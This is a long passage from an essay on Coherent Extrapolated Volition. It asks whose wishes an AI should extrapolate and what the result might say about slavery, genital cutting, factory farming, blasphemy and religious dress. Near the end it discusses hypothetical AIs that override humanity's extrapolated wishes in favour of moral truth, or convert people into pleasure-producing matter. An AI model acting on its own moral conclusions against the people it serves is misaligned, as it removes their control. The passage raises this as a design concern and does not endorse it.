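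Moret illustrates the problem by imagining an AI that extrapolates only men's volition. Women's interests would then count only to the extent that men cared about them after ideal reflection. Men might care about women as much as about themselves, but it would be reckless to rely on this if we could extrapolate everyone. We would have even less reason to rely on it if men had a history of keeping women in cages and killing them for a trivial pleasure. Moret thinks factory farming should similarly make us doubt that extrapolated humans would protect animals.

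The comparison shows that under CEV the protection of animals depends entirely on human sympathy. The comparison is weaker evidence that this sympathy would fail. People easily ignore factory farms because they never see them, and extrapolation would remove that ignorance. Another commenter on Tomasik's essay notes that the public that buys factory-farmed meat also supports laws against cruelty to animals. However, many of the students who studied the ethics of meat kept buying it.

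One commenter defends extrapolating only humans, arguing that any ethics for humans must start from what humans are like, and that this determines how much weight chickens should get. Another replies that we count people who can't understand or follow moral rules, and would want others to count us if we lost that ability. This is a good reason to think that chickens matter, but not that the AI should extrapolate their wishes, because we can protect a hen without doing that. But CEV acts only on wishes, so if the AI extrapolates only humans, a hen's welfare can affect the result only if some human wants it to.

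### A wider base is somebody's choice too

Moret proposes extrapolating the wishes of every being that has more than a negligible chance of being sentient (able to have good or bad experiences). The AI would model, for example, a squirrel that could reflect on its life. He admits we have no idea what such a squirrel would want, but he thinks it would at least want not to suffer. If a plan caused suffering on a vast scale, the wishes of all its victims would count against it.

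Someone would still have to decide that sentience is what matters, how likely a being must be to have it, and whether a hen's wish counts as much as a person's. Farmers keep more than 20 billion chickens, so chickens would outvote humans if each had an equal share. If insects can feel, the 10^18 of them that Tomasik mentions would outvote everyone else. He objects that if you draw a line around who counts, you are "already inserting your values into the process", but this is equally true of a line around all sentient beings. He accepts this and says he wants to build in his own answers.

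A reader of the Arbital article lists other bases for deciding whose wishes count, such as including everyone who has ever lived, or the people who would have existed in future generations. A rich person might want the AI to weight people by their current influence. The reader doubts that any of these is obvious enough for everyone to agree on, and points out that equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators. If the aim is to prevent conflict, it might make more sense to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to sabotage the project. This exposes a weakness in Yudkowsky's political argument, because if keeping the peace justifies excluding pigs, it could also justify giving an investor more influence than a villager.

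Every way of drawing the line requires a judgement, but some may still be better than others. Moret can appeal to the principle from democratic theory that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, which doesn't depend on being fond of animals. Yudkowsky can appeal to caution, since he would start with the humans alive today and let the extrapolated majority decide whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. Humans could widen a narrow base in this way, but they might never get enough votes to narrow a wide one. However, outsiders would have to rely on insiders to let them in. All-male parliaments did eventually give women the vote, but only after women had campaigned for it for decades, which chimpanzees can't do.

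Neither critic is certain that CEV should have a wider base in practice. Moret warns that people who oppose including animals might react so strongly that animals end up worse off. Accidents could also be worse, for example if an AI created huge numbers of digital minds and misjudged how much they suffered. Tomasik wrote that in 2013 and 2014 he became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV, because cooperation means not getting everything you want in order to avoid getting nothing.

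### People who don't exist yet

Future people may vastly outnumber the living. Yudkowsky says he values their lives, but he thinks at least some of the key decisions rightly belong to people alive now, who will create the minds that later reconsider those decisions. Future people would therefore influence CEV only through living people's concern for them, unless whatever replaced CEV gave them a say.

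It isn't clear how the AI could ask future people in advance. *Persons in Prospect*, by the philosopher David Velleman, describes what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. If we waste resources today, people in the twenty-second century may suffer shortages. But if we had lived differently, their ancestors would have had children with different people or at different times, so these particular people would never have been born.

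A change in marriage customs would also change who is born, and more directly. If families stopped requiring genital cutting for brides, different couples would marry, and after a few generations hardly anyone in the region would have existed under the old custom. People in either future could be glad of the AI's choice because they owe their lives to it, so the AI can't use their gladness to decide between the two futures.

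Moret proposes that the AI add each being to the base when it begins to exist. He rejects the simpler idea of satisfying everyone expected to exist after the AI acts, since the AI could then create vast numbers of minds that are easy to please. Under his rule, the beings already in the base decide which new ones the AI creates.

This may stop the AI from manipulating the base, but people could still do so by having more children. In the discussion of Tomasik's essay, one commenter worries about someone who clones himself faster than average until his values dominate. Large families have the same effect more slowly. If couples in a community that cuts its daughters have six children each and couples elsewhere have two, support for cutting could grow without anyone changing their mind. Limiting the base to people alive today avoids this, but it excludes those who will live with the result the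 longest.

### Which adult does a baby become?

The AI can extrapolate an adult's volition from her existing beliefs and wishes, but a six-month-old has no beliefs about marriage or God to correct. The AI has to model the baby growing up, and the same baby could grow into very different adults.

Yudkowsky used infants to explain why the AI shouldn't simply carry out each individual's extrapolated wish. Nothing in a baby's mind specifies that it should become an ordinary adult. He fears that if the AI took a baby's present psychology too literally and only made it more powerful, it would create a "super-infant" that never became recognisably human. People with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease raise a similar problem, because their own extrapolated wishes might not include what others would consider a rescue.

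Yudkowsky thinks it would be a terrible mistake to divert infants from becoming human, though he accepts that a later civilisation might ask what right we had to judge. He would leave the decision to humanity as a whole, which might, for example, require every six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before choosing what to become next.

This gives other people power over how a child grows up. Nearly everyone agrees that babies should become adults, but they disagree about what sort of adults. If the AI models the baby growing up in a village that practises cutting, she may be cut at six and, at thirty, want the same for her own daughters. If it models her growing up uncut, she may be horrified by the idea at thirty. Both women know far more than the baby does, and both have grown up with other people. If the AI models only the first upbringing, it will count her approval of cutting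 as the baby's extrapolated wish, even though the practice helped produce that approval.

The AI could model both upbringings and compare the adults' views.

| The adult who had the procedure | The adult who didn't | What the comparison suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Is glad she had it | Wishes she had had it | The child would want it either way |
| Wishes she hadn't had it | Is glad she didn't | The child would reject it either way |
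| Is glad she had it | Is glad she didn't | Each approves of her own upbringing |
| Wishes she hadn't had it | Wishes she had had it | She would regret either choice |

The hardest cases for CEV are those in which a child would grow up to approve of whichever choice was made for them. Male circumcision may often be such a case, since many circumcised men seem content and few uncircumcised men ask for the operation. If the AI asked only one of the two adults a baby could become, it would mistake his contentment with his own upbringing for a reason to choose that upbringing for the baby.

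Harman (2009), in *I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines arguments that a choice is right because someone will later be glad of it. One of her cases concerns parents deciding whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they refuse, the child may grow up to love his deaf friends and his sign language, and be glad that they refused. He may be quite reasonable to feel this way, because he is attached to the life he has. But with the implant he might have had equally good reason to be glad of a different life. His gladness therefore doesn't show that his parents chose well. (People reasonably disagree about whether such early surgery is in a deaf child's interest.)

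Bioethics Today's *The Impossibility of Regret* quotes the philosopher R. Jay Wallace, who sees no inconsistency in being glad of one's own disability and choosing for one's children not to have it. Similarly, a woman may be glad of the life she had after she was cut and still not want her daughter cut. The AI should therefore not treat an adult's acceptance of what happened to her as a wish for it to happen to another child.

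The AI could also extrapolate the two adults further by showing each how her upbringing shaped her view and what her life would have been like otherwise. If the woman who had the procedure concluded that she would have been just as content without it, her approval would give the AI no reason to have it done to a child. But each woman might still prefer her own life, in which case the child's extrapolated wish would have a lot of spread.

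Yudkowsky's rule of leaving options open in such cases seems to favour waiting. An uncut woman can usually choose the operation later, but a woman cut as a child can't undo it. Waiting also closes some options, though. Parents who believe that God commands circumcision on the eighth day can't fulfil that duty when their son is eighteen, and he can't choose then to have grown up circumcised among his people. Whether he cares about this as a man may depend partly on whether his parents waited.

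## What would it conclude about particular practices?

Any answer is a guess, and Yudkowsky wanted to charge people for making such guesses. We can make a better guess by asking why people support a practice, how much of that support would remain if they knew more and thought longer, and who would still object. Slavery, the genital cutting of children, eating animals, punishing blasphemy and adult religious dress are very different cases. Nobody has a way to calculate how confident to be about each, so we can only judge it roughly.

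### Slavery

If the AI had extrapolated the volition of everyone in the United States in 1860, it would almost certainly have rejected slavery, since few people have ever wanted anything as strongly and clearly as enslaved people wanted to be free. The result is less clear if it had extrapolated only the slave owners' volition, and people who discuss CEV online have argued about this.

One participant thought that slave owners would have come to value black and white people about equally. Another asked what would happen if the owners held the superiority of white people as a terminal value. The first replied that education can change even terminal values. To think the owners' racism would survive extrapolation, we would have to believe either that the facts justify racism or that the owners' basic standards of reasoning were radically unlike ours. A third participant expected extrapolated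 owners to reject slavery, because the historical arguments for it were poor, but wouldn't have been hugely surprised if they had kept it. On this view, CEV would be no better than the people whose wishes go into it.

The first participant's reasoning has a gap, because a slave owner could know all the facts and reason well, yet not care what happened to the people he owned. In another exchange, someone argued that American slavery hadn't required false beliefs, only that white people didn't particularly care about black people. False beliefs can also encourage caring, as when an atheist thinks his neighbours are kind because they wrongly believe we are all children of one God. On this view, ending slavery was a moral achievement, unlike the discovery that the earth goes round the sun. An opponent asked why slavery's defenders had then gone to so much trouble to write books full of false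 claims about black people. The answer was that both sides in any political dispute use bad arguments, particularly when they need to win over the public.

The books are some evidence that some owners cared whether their slaves suffered, since a man who doesn't care has little reason to persuade himself that they are happy. But he may have good reason to persuade other people, so we can't tell from the books how many owners needed to believe them. We can at least check how much of the public case for slavery would have held up if people had been better informed.

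Slaveholders often claimed that slaves were better off than free workers because owners, unlike northern employers, didn't turn them out in a recession. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning from History with Elizabeth Anderson*, the American philosopher answers that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Historians also estimate that an enslaved baby could expect to live only 21 or 22 years, about half as long as a white baby. An owner who knew what the AI knows could not have kept believing that slaves were better off.

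He would also have had to give up the belief that black people were naturally inferior. Many eighteenth-century opponents of slavery replied that slavery itself had caused whatever inferiority its defenders thought they saw. But Jorati (2025) points out in *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* that some writers then used the same idea to oppose immediate abolition, arguing that slavery had left many people unable to live good lives in freedom. Correcting one false belief had led some people to another, which is a reason for the AI to correct all of the owner's false beliefs before asking what he wants.

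The religious defence of slavery was stronger. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) describes a slaveholder named Brisbane who was persuaded by abolitionist arguments. He bought back the slaves he had sold, took them north, freed them, and wrote a bestselling book that used the Bible to argue against slavery. Anderson doubts that his reasoning was good, because the Bible nowhere prohibits slavery and contains laws regulating it. Some other antislavery Protestants had to argue that slavery had been acceptable in biblical times and had since become a sin. CEV is meant to count only valid arguments, so if Brisbane's were bad, his extrapolated self would have needed other arguments to reach the same conclusion.

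Anderson thinks that argument alone did little to end slavery. Both sides accepted principles such as the Golden Rule but disagreed about how to apply them. White abolitionists also shared many racist and biblical premises with their opponents, so making everyone's beliefs more coherent didn't clearly favour abolition. The French philosopher Condorcet thought slavery violated people's rights, but wanted to free most slaves only after decades. He demanded equal rights for women immediately, and Anderson takes the difference as a sign of bias. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, John Newton, who later wrote "Amazing Grace", was deeply religious but captained slave ships without scruples. He looked back on this with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

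In Anderson's account, slaveholders were too powerful to notice their own bias until other people forced them to. Slaves ran away, broke tools and published accounts of their lives, while abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. After emancipation, Anderson says, freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States shaped what freedom meant by disputing their terms of work. She draws rather large conclusions from this history, and argument may have mattered more in Britain, where few voters had met a slave. But her account suggests that a slaveholder given another fifty years to think might only produce a cleverer defence of slavery.

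Resistance can change an owner's mind in two ways. It shows him that his slaves hate their condition, and it makes keeping them more expensive. The AI could supply the information without resistance, and it should ignore the expense, because an owner who gives in to save money hasn't learned that slavery is wrong. He probably needs to grow up among black people who are his equals and can tell him when he is talking nonsense. CEV provides for this when it extrapolates everyone together. If it extrapolated only the owners, it would lose both the votes of the enslaved and the people best able to correct the owners' mistakes.

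On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Brown argues that only one lasting and successful movement against slavery has ever arisen, in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several societies to have arrived at it independently. So we shouldn't assume that any society would abolish slavery if it thought for long enough. But the societies that failed to abolish it gave their slaves no say, and CEV would include the slaves. We can therefore be very confident that CEV would reject slavery if it extrapolated everybody, but only moderately confident if it extrapolated owners alone, because some of them might still enjoy being masters even if they knew everything.

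### Genital cutting of children

The imaginary mother from earlier had reasons involving health, marriage, God and loyalty. Scholars of genital cutting also disagree about whether the cutting of girls, boys and intersex children (those born with sex characteristics that don't fit typical definitions of male or female) should be judged by the same standard. Applying CEV would require determining whether genital cutting is one practice or several.

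*Medically Unnecessary Genital Cutting and the Rights of the Child* (Brussels Collaboration on Bodily Integrity, 2019) discusses a Detroit court case in which prosecutors accused a doctor of cutting girls from the Dawoodi Bohra, a Muslim sect. The sect typically nicks, scrapes or removes part of the girls' clitoral hood. It also circumcises boys, which is much more invasive, but American law banned only the cutting of girls.

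The Collaboration, a large international group of doctors and scholars, thinks the law should depend less on how much harm the cutting does and more on whether the person consents. It argues that cutting a person's genitals without consent usually violates their right to bodily integrity, even if the cut is slight and heals well. It makes an exception when the person can't consent and the operation is medically necessary, meaning it is the least harmful way to deal with a serious threat that can't wait. A likely health benefit isn't enough, because people can weigh such benefits for themselves when they are older. This reasoning doesn't depend on the child's sex, so it applies to boys and intersex children as well as girls.

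The group's later article, *Genital Modifications in Prepubescent Minors* (2024), applies the argument to licensed clinicians. It leaves out religious ceremonies and takes no position on criminal law. Brian Earp, a philosopher at Oxford and a leading member of the group, wants clinicians to give boys and intersex children the protection that girls already have. Richard Shweder, an American anthropologist, agrees that Western countries apply a double standard, but he thinks a state that lets parents circumcise their sons should also tolerate procedures on their daughters that are no more severe.

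Other people think that cutting girls and cutting boys can be judged separately, for example because they believe cutting girls expresses men's control over women. Infibulation is plainly much worse morally than the usual circumcision of a boy. But the difference lies mainly in what is done to the child, and it disappears or reverses when we compare circumcision with a ritual nick of a girl. The severity of the operation seems a better reason for separating cases than the sex of the child.

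Earp and Shweder both co-wrote *Harms of the current global anti-FGM campaign* (Ahmadu, Bader and colleagues, 2025), a 26-author essay that caused an uproar that year. It argues that campaigners against female genital mutilation (FGM) present the most extreme form as typical and ignore women who value the practice. It also argues that this has led doctors to question patients about their genitals during unrelated appointments, and officials to treat whole migrant communities as suspects. In one Australian case, two girls underwent medical examinations over six years before both sides agreed that nobody had injured them. The 26 co-authors disagree about the cutting itself. Some oppose all cutting that is neither voluntary nor medically necessary, some would allow religious or customary practices for boys but not for girls, and others would leave the decision to parents unless there is serious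 harm.

The essay drew fierce criticism. UnHerd (2025) charged that it presented abuse as a misunderstood cultural practice. Why Evolution Is True's *Kathleen Stock on female genital mutilation, cultural relativism* (2025) reports the philosopher's critique and says the essay seems to whitewash FGM. AWRA Group's *Violence against girls is not a thought experiment* concedes that the worries about racial profiling and heavy-handed safeguarding are real, and that survivors have raised them for decades, but objects that scholars keep holding these debates without the survivors. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Rethinking the Ethics and Politics of the Global Campaign* describes a podcast in which Earp and two other speakers discussed the essay without denying that cutting does harm or that children need protection.

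Much of this controversy is about campaigns against the practice, and a person can think a practice is wrong but dislike how governments fight it. An article in The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, describes people who want gradual change because they think heavy policing drives cutting underground. CEV would also have to address methods, but only after determining whether extrapolated people wanted the cutting to stop.

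Some of the other disputed points are factual. Burrage (2026), in *Are anti-FGM campaigns harmful*, calls FGM a leading cause of death among girls in the regions that practise it, while Ahmadu and colleagues endorse a research summary that describes serious long-term complications as the exception. They can't both be right about the same kind of cutting. The AI would know how many girls die, how often cutting causes trauma or reduces sexual pleasure, and whether hearing that they were mutilated makes some women feel worse. Ahmadu and colleagues also report that migrants who expect to stay in the West overwhelmingly give up cutting. This suggests that many parents' support depends on their surroundings, although these parents also face prison if they continue.

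Answering the factual questions wouldn't end the disagreement about bodily integrity. Suppose everyone learned that a ritual nick does no lasting damage. People who opposed it because of the damage might change their minds, but the Brussels Collaboration would have no reason to, since it thinks a doctor can wrong a child without harming her. Ahmadu and colleagues describe communities in which people see a person's body as belonging partly to wider kin. A mother from such a community might agree with the Collaboration about every medical fact but still deny that her daughter's body is the daughter's alone.

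Parents' authority raises a similar problem, because parents also choose a child's language, school and religion, and none of these choices is easy to undo. The Collaboration's best answer is that genitals are unusually private, and that a child may grow up to reject the values for which her parents had her cut. But some parents will say that belonging to their people matters more than having the choice. Religious parents would still need to know whether God commands the practice.

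Reflection might also make some Western opponents of FGM less comfortable. A father who is horrified by a nick to a girl's genitals but has his son circumcised out of habit would have to explain the difference. If he can't, he may decide against circumcising his son or become more tolerant of the nick. Either would be consistent, so he would need some other reason to choose between them.

The verdict would therefore probably differ by practice. We can be fairly confident that extrapolated people would want to end infibulation and other severe forms of cutting, because these cause injuries that parents would hate to inflict and because the marriage-related reasons for them would mostly disappear if everyone stopped. We should have little confidence in any prediction about ritual nicks and the circumcision of boys. Many parents might accept a ceremony without cutting and let the child decide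 later, but those who still thought that God or their people required an operation in infancy would not.

### Eating animals

Most people who eat meat don't want animals to suffer, but they do want their dinner to be tasty, cheap and familiar. In *The vegan life, abstract theory, and moral motivation*, a philosophical dialogue, a character tries vegetarianism for a week, is miserable without fried chicken, and complains that he can't keep eating out. His friend responds that vegetables are cheaper than meat and starts describing a soup, rather than giving him another argument about animals.

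These preferences are instrumental, so meat made without animals would satisfy them if it tasted as good and cost no more. Habit would not be much of an obstacle, because people could keep eating identical food. Much of the support for factory farming would probably disappear, even if nobody's moral views had changed.

Views about animals' moral standing could still differ. The blog The Ethical Economist tests them with an imagined society that farms severely disabled humans whose mental abilities and capacity for welfare are comparable to those of pigs or cows. Nearly everyone would find this monstrous. A person who thinks farming pigs is fine because they are less intelligent than us then has to explain why the same reason doesn't apply to these humans. He could decide that intelligence was never his real reason and that he cares about humans because they are human. Others may call that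 a prejudice, but it isn't a mistake about pigs, and it might survive reflection.

The philosopher Nick Zangwill argues that eating meat benefits farm animals, because they have lives worth living and would otherwise not have existed. He thinks this gives us a duty to eat them. His argument requires that the animals' lives be worth living, so it can't support keeping a hen in conditions that make her life worse than not existing. A careful follower of Zangwill who fully understood how the hen feels would presumably want to close the worst farms and keep the best.

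Hens are less able than enslaved people to correct anybody's mistake, because they can't publish their life stories or organise a boycott. But they can show some of what they want. In experiments, hens have pushed through heavy doors to reach a nest before laying. This is the same general kind of evidence as an enslaved person's escape, though much harder to interpret.

We can be moderately confident that CEV would end factory farming, since most people would lose nothing they wanted and some would gain a great deal. It would be less likely to ban all killing of animals, because hunters, people who sacrifice animals, and farmers who give their cattle good lives could object. If factory farms closed only because better food was available, extrapolated people might still disagree about what we owe to animals.

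### Punishing blasphemy

People want to punish blasphemy for various reasons, some of which are easy to test. They may expect mockery of religion to cause riots or make others lose their faith. The AI could compare countries with and without blasphemy laws and tell them whether this happens. It could also tell them how courts use these laws. In 2010 a Pakistani court sentenced Asia Bibi, a Christian farm worker, to death for blasphemy after a quarrel with other women over drinking water, and she spent eight years in prison before the Supreme Court acquitted her. A devout Muslim could be appalled by this and still believe that real blasphemy deserves punishment.

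Other reasons for supporting blasphemy laws are religious, such as the belief that God commands the punishment or that it saves souls. If fuller knowledge showed that God exists and wants courts to punish blasphemers, many people who now oppose these laws might come to support them. If it showed that God exists and wants mockers left alone, believers would have a religious reason to repeal the laws. If it showed that there is no God, people would stop believing that he commands the punishment, and would probably stop supporting it for that reason.

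A prediction about CEV therefore depends on what the predictor believes about religion. Let $G$ be the claim that God exists and wants people to punish blasphemy, and let $S$ be the outcome in which extrapolated humanity supports doing so. Then

$$P(S) = P(G)\,P(S \mid G) + P(\text{not } G)\,P(S \mid \text{not } G)$$

Suppose everyone agrees that the chance of $S$ is 90% if $G$ is true and 5% if it is false. A believer who is 95% sure of $G$ would conclude that CEV has about an 86% chance of supporting punishment. A sceptic who gives $G$ a probability of 1% would put the chance at about 6%. They agree about how extrapolation works, so their predictions differ only because they started with different beliefs about God.

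A secular writer who says that CEV would obviously abolish blasphemy laws has therefore assumed what the believer denies. The AI might never find out whether $G$ is true. People who knew what it knew would then be uncertain too, and might reasonably disagree about what to do.

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes judging a social change by the process that produced it, to avoid begging the question. If a society changed its rules after reducing its biases or trying out a new way of living, we have some reason to think the change was progress. Her example is the abolition of slavery, but we could apply the same test to Ireland, where about 65% of voters chose in 2018 to remove the offence of blasphemy from the constitution. We can observe what happens to public order and religious life there, but no such experiment can show whether the change offended God, which a believer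 may consider the most important question.

Many believers hold that faith is worthless if people profess it out of fear, or that God, not a magistrate, should judge blasphemers. John Locke, a Christian, argued in 1689 that force can't produce sincere belief. These arguments may persuade believers who keep their religion, so people might not want blasphemy laws even if God turned out to exist. The arguments are less persuasive to someone who wants the law mainly to protect God's honour, since a law can stop public blasphemy without changing what people believe.

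The wish to punish blasphemy could also outlast religion. People who no longer believe in God may still feel that mocking the prophet insults their grandparents, much as some patriots would jail anyone who burns the flag. But they would have to defend punishing other people for an insult, and a person who would rather be less easily provoked might lose the wish to punish. We can be moderately confident that CEV would probably leave people free to blaspheme if $G$ is false, but it is hard to justify much confidence without assuming anything about $G$.

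### Adult religious dress

A grown woman who covers her hair because she believes God wants her to can stop when she chooses. Her belief may be false, as the blasphemy judge's may be, but if it is, the consequences fall mostly on her. People who think she is mistaken can therefore let her continue without leaving anyone else to suffer for it. This is the main reason to expect CEV to tolerate religious dress even if extrapolated people disagreed about the religion.

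A woman who wears a veil may also have reasons that wouldn't change whatever she learned about God. She might like how it looks, or wear it to show that she isn't ashamed of her family. Opponents sometimes say that the veil harms women in general by suggesting that they are responsible for men's self-control. That is a serious argument, and it might persuade extrapolated women to take the veil off, but it is a very weak argument for having the AI forbid it.

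Not everyone who wears religious dress has chosen it. Iranian law requires women to cover their hair. After Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police in 2022, many women took off their headscarves in public, so plainly some had been wearing them only because the state made them. Pressure can also come from a husband's threats, an employer, or neighbours who stop visiting. Some of this pressure would be hard to remove without controlling other people, since an aunt is entitled to think her niece's clothes are shameful.

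A useful test is whether the woman would still cover herself if nobody punished or shunned her for stopping. If she would, her preference is her own, even though her upbringing helped to form it. If she wouldn't, her preference depends on how others behave, and the AI could help her by protecting her from threats or by making it easier for her to live elsewhere. Banning the scarf would relieve her only by pressuring everyone who wants to wear one. France banned face coverings in public places in 2010. A Muslim woman who challenged the ban said that nobody in her family had pressed her to wear a veil, but the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2014.

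Extrapolated people would probably want women to be free both to wear religious dress and to refuse it. We can be fairly confident of this, but less confident about how far the AI should protect women from milder disapproval. A father might still want his grown daughter to cover her hair, but his wish is about her life and would conflict with her own clear wish to decide. The same reasoning seems to apply to an adult woman who wants a ritual genital operation. Ahmadu and colleagues complain that Western countries forbid this to women from some communities while allowing similar operations for cosmetic reasons. Surgery is harder to reverse than a choice of clothing, so extrapolated people might want stronger evidence that nobody had pressured the woman into it, but they would have little reason to require this only of women from Africa or Asia.

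### The five compared

| Practice | What support rests on | What idealisation would probably remove | What might remain | Likeliest outcome | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | Profit, racist beliefs, scripture | Belief in natural inferiority and happy slaves | Indifference, pleasure in mastery | Rejection | Very high if everyone counts, moderate for owners alone |
| Genital cutting of children | Health beliefs, marriage, religion, loyalty | False health beliefs, fear that no one will marry an uncut girl | Religious duty, belonging, parents' claim to decide | An end to severe forms, no clear answer on minor cutting of girls or on male circumcision | Fairly high for severe forms, low for the rest |
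| Eating animals | Taste, habit, cost, views of animals' standing | Most need for factory farms, given good substitutes | Belief that animals matter less, hunting, sacrifice | An end to factory farming, some killing allowed | Moderate for factory farms, low for a full ban |
| Punishing blasphemy | Religious claims, public order, honour | Mistakes about the law's effects, and religious claims if they are false | A true command if there is one, or loyalty and offence | Freedom to blaspheme if God doesn't want it punished | Moderate on that condition, low without it |
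| Adult religious dress | Faith, modesty, identity, pressure | Fear of punishment or shunning | Sincere faith or taste | Freedom to wear it or refuse | Fairly high |

These verdicts depend more on whether those who bear the burden of a practice have wishes that CEV counts than on how cruel the practice is. CEV has no rule against cruelty, and factory farms are crueller than many of the other practices. Enslaved people had clear and strong wishes of their own. A baby's later wishes may depend on whether he was circumcised, and a hen depends on human sympathy. The woman in the headscarf bears the burden herself and can change her mind, so others have less reason to object.

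The outcome also depends heavily on why people support a practice. If they want it only as a means to something else, as with factory farming, a better means may end it even if the moral argument is never settled. If their reasons depend on facts that anyone can check, such as how long slaves lived, fuller knowledge should bring their views closer together. The outcome is much harder to predict for religious duties, such as punishing a blasphemer or circumcising a son, because people who disagree about God will disagree about what everyone would learn.

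The confidence levels are somewhat suspect, because most of these outcomes are what a secular liberal would have hoped for anyway. Slavery is a partial exception, since people of almost every outlook now condemn it. For the other practices, a useful check would be to ask a devout Muslim, a Hindu vegetarian and a Dawoodi Bohra mother to fill in the same table. Where their answers matched, we would have better grounds for confidence than any one person's guess provides.

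## Would its endorsement make a practice right?

Most of the guesses about particular practices would please a secular liberal, but they could be wrong. Suppose the AI works as designed and finds strong and clear agreement among everyone's extrapolated wishes that parents should go on cutting their daughters' genitals. The doctor who thinks nobody should ever cut a child would be appalled. She could decide that she was wrong about cutting, or that humanity's idealised wishes are wrong. Her choice will depend partly on what she thinks "wrong" means.

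### Right for whom?

Yudkowsky has a theory of what "right" means, and on that theory CEV's endorsement wouldn't settle the matter. According to Arbital, a person who asks what is right is asking what would come out of extrapolating her own mind as it is at that moment. Nobody can carry out the extrapolation, so everyone is uncertain about the answer. Write $E(b)$ for the result of extrapolating a mind $b$, and $C$ for the step that looks for agreement. Then

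$$\text{right, when the doctor says it} = E(b_{\text{doctor}})$$

$$\text{CEV} = C\big(E(b_1), E(b_2), \dots, E(b_n)\big)$$

A person's idealised values can differ from humanity's. If the doctor's idealised self still opposed cutting, "cutting is wrong" would be true when she said it, whatever the rest of humanity wanted.

A person can still be mistaken about what is right. In *The Meaning of Right*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky explains that "should" stands for a computation too long to write down. It includes the arguments that would sway a person if she heard them, as well as the things she values now. He can therefore say that people who once enslaved their defeated enemies made a moral error, although they thought they were acting rightly. His explanation works only if some argument would have moved them, because a slave owner whom no argument could move would be making no error by his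 own standard.

Yudkowsky accepts something similar about machines. An AI that only wants paperclips doesn't disagree with us about what is right, because it isn't asking that question, and no argument will make it care. This is harder to say about a neighbour who uses the same moral words and seems to be arguing with us. Yudkowsky hopes that humans mostly share one moral question, but Arbital calls it unlikely that all of them do.

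Yudkowsky's theory ties "right" to the mind a person has now, and Arbital explains why with the example of a pill that makes people want to murder children. If "right" meant whatever a person wanted at the time, anyone could make murder right by taking the pill. On Yudkowsky's theory, what a person who takes the pill means by "right" depends on her mind before the pill, so afterwards she would want something that isn't right. Arbital compares this to counting apples, since a pill that makes someone see seven apples on a table with six doesn't add an apple.

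One commenter on *The Meaning of Right* noticed that CEV guards against this kind of corruption in any one person but not in everybody. If someone put the pill in the world's water supply the day before the AI ran, the AI would extrapolate the altered minds. It might undo the damage, or it might find that humanity coherently wanted murder. That result would still be wrong in the sense people meant the day before. A century of propaganda could corrupt everyone's values in the same way, but more slowly.

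The philosopher G. E. Moore published a famous argument against definitions of goodness in 1903. "My extrapolated volition endorses this, but is it good?" sounds like a real question, while "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" doesn't. Moore would infer that goodness must be something other than what extrapolated volition endorses. Arbital replies that two things can be identical even if seeing this takes a great deal of thought. Heat turned out to be the disordered motion of particles, which nobody could have learned by thinking about the word. That is a fair answer to Moore, but it only shows that goodness could be what extrapolated volition endorses, whereas physicists had experiments to support their claim about heat.

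Yudkowsky says that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it. If he disagreed with the result, it might rest on reasons he hadn't thought of, the extrapolation might have gone wrong, or his own idealised self might be in the minority. But he calls disagreeing with one's own extrapolated volition silly and dangerous, because it means inventing excuses to reject a good answer.

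The doctor should therefore ask the AI about herself. If it is trustworthy and tells her that she would stop eating cows after thinking for long enough, Arbital says she has learned something about whether eating them is right. If it told her that she would also come to favour cutting girls, she would have to conclude, on this theory, that cutting was right all along, though many people would sooner conclude that the AI was broken.

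### If morality doesn't depend on us

A moral realist has a simpler answer for the doctor. If cutting is wrong because of what it does to a girl, it is still wrong even if idealised adults, including an idealised version of the doctor, would want it.

Yudkowsky rejects one form of this view, on which rightness is a basic, non-natural property of events. He pictures this property as a tiny tag attached to each event. He objects that nobody has found such tags, that our brains couldn't perceive them, and that it is unclear why we should care about them or how we could have evolved to. He adds that if somebody could swap the tags, murdering children would become good, which is absurd. Realists would reasonably call this a caricature. Most of them hold that an act's moral properties depend on its other features, such as the pain it causes, so nobody could swap the tag without changing those features.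 But how we could detect such a property is a serious question, and realists still disagree about the answer.

He also thinks CEV would still work if he turned out to be wrong, because extrapolated people would find and act on any moral argument so compelling that anyone with an open mind must accept it. This reasoning covers moral truths that people can discover and that would then move them, but not a truth that idealised people would fully understand and not care about.

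In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considered a more direct approach, in which the builders would tell the AI to do what is morally right and let it use its greater intelligence to work out what that is. They wouldn't have to decide whether to include hens among those whose wishes are extrapolated, or how many years of reflection to model. If genital cutting of girls were wrong, the AI would refuse to support it even if all of extrapolated humanity wanted it to. If the AI found that there were no moral truths of the required kind, it could fall back on CEV or shut down.

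The builders might give the AI the wrong idea of "morally right". Arbital argues that nobody can program in a word, so the builders need a question that the AI can compute. Somebody who claims to know nothing about morality has no grounds for rejecting "maximise paperclips" as the answer. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky makes the same point with the rule "Do whatever Emperor Ming says". Anyone who is sure that this isn't the whole of morality already knows something about morality. The builders would have to put some of that knowledge into the AI, and their prejudices could go in with it.

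The other danger is that the AI might understand morality correctly and the result might be terrible for us. If only the total amount of pleasure matters, for example, the AI might convert everything, including people, into whatever arrangement of matter produces the most of it. Bostrom therefore describes a compromise in which the AI does whatever CEV prefers among the acts that morality permits. Extrapolated humanity would then decide whether to allow cutting only if cutting isn't wrong.

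Realism therefore offers less protection against abhorrent results than the doctor may hope, because the moral truth could itself be abhorrent. If God exists and requires the punishment of blasphemers, an AI that does what is right might punish them, even if extrapolated humanity would have let them go.

### Why care what we would want?

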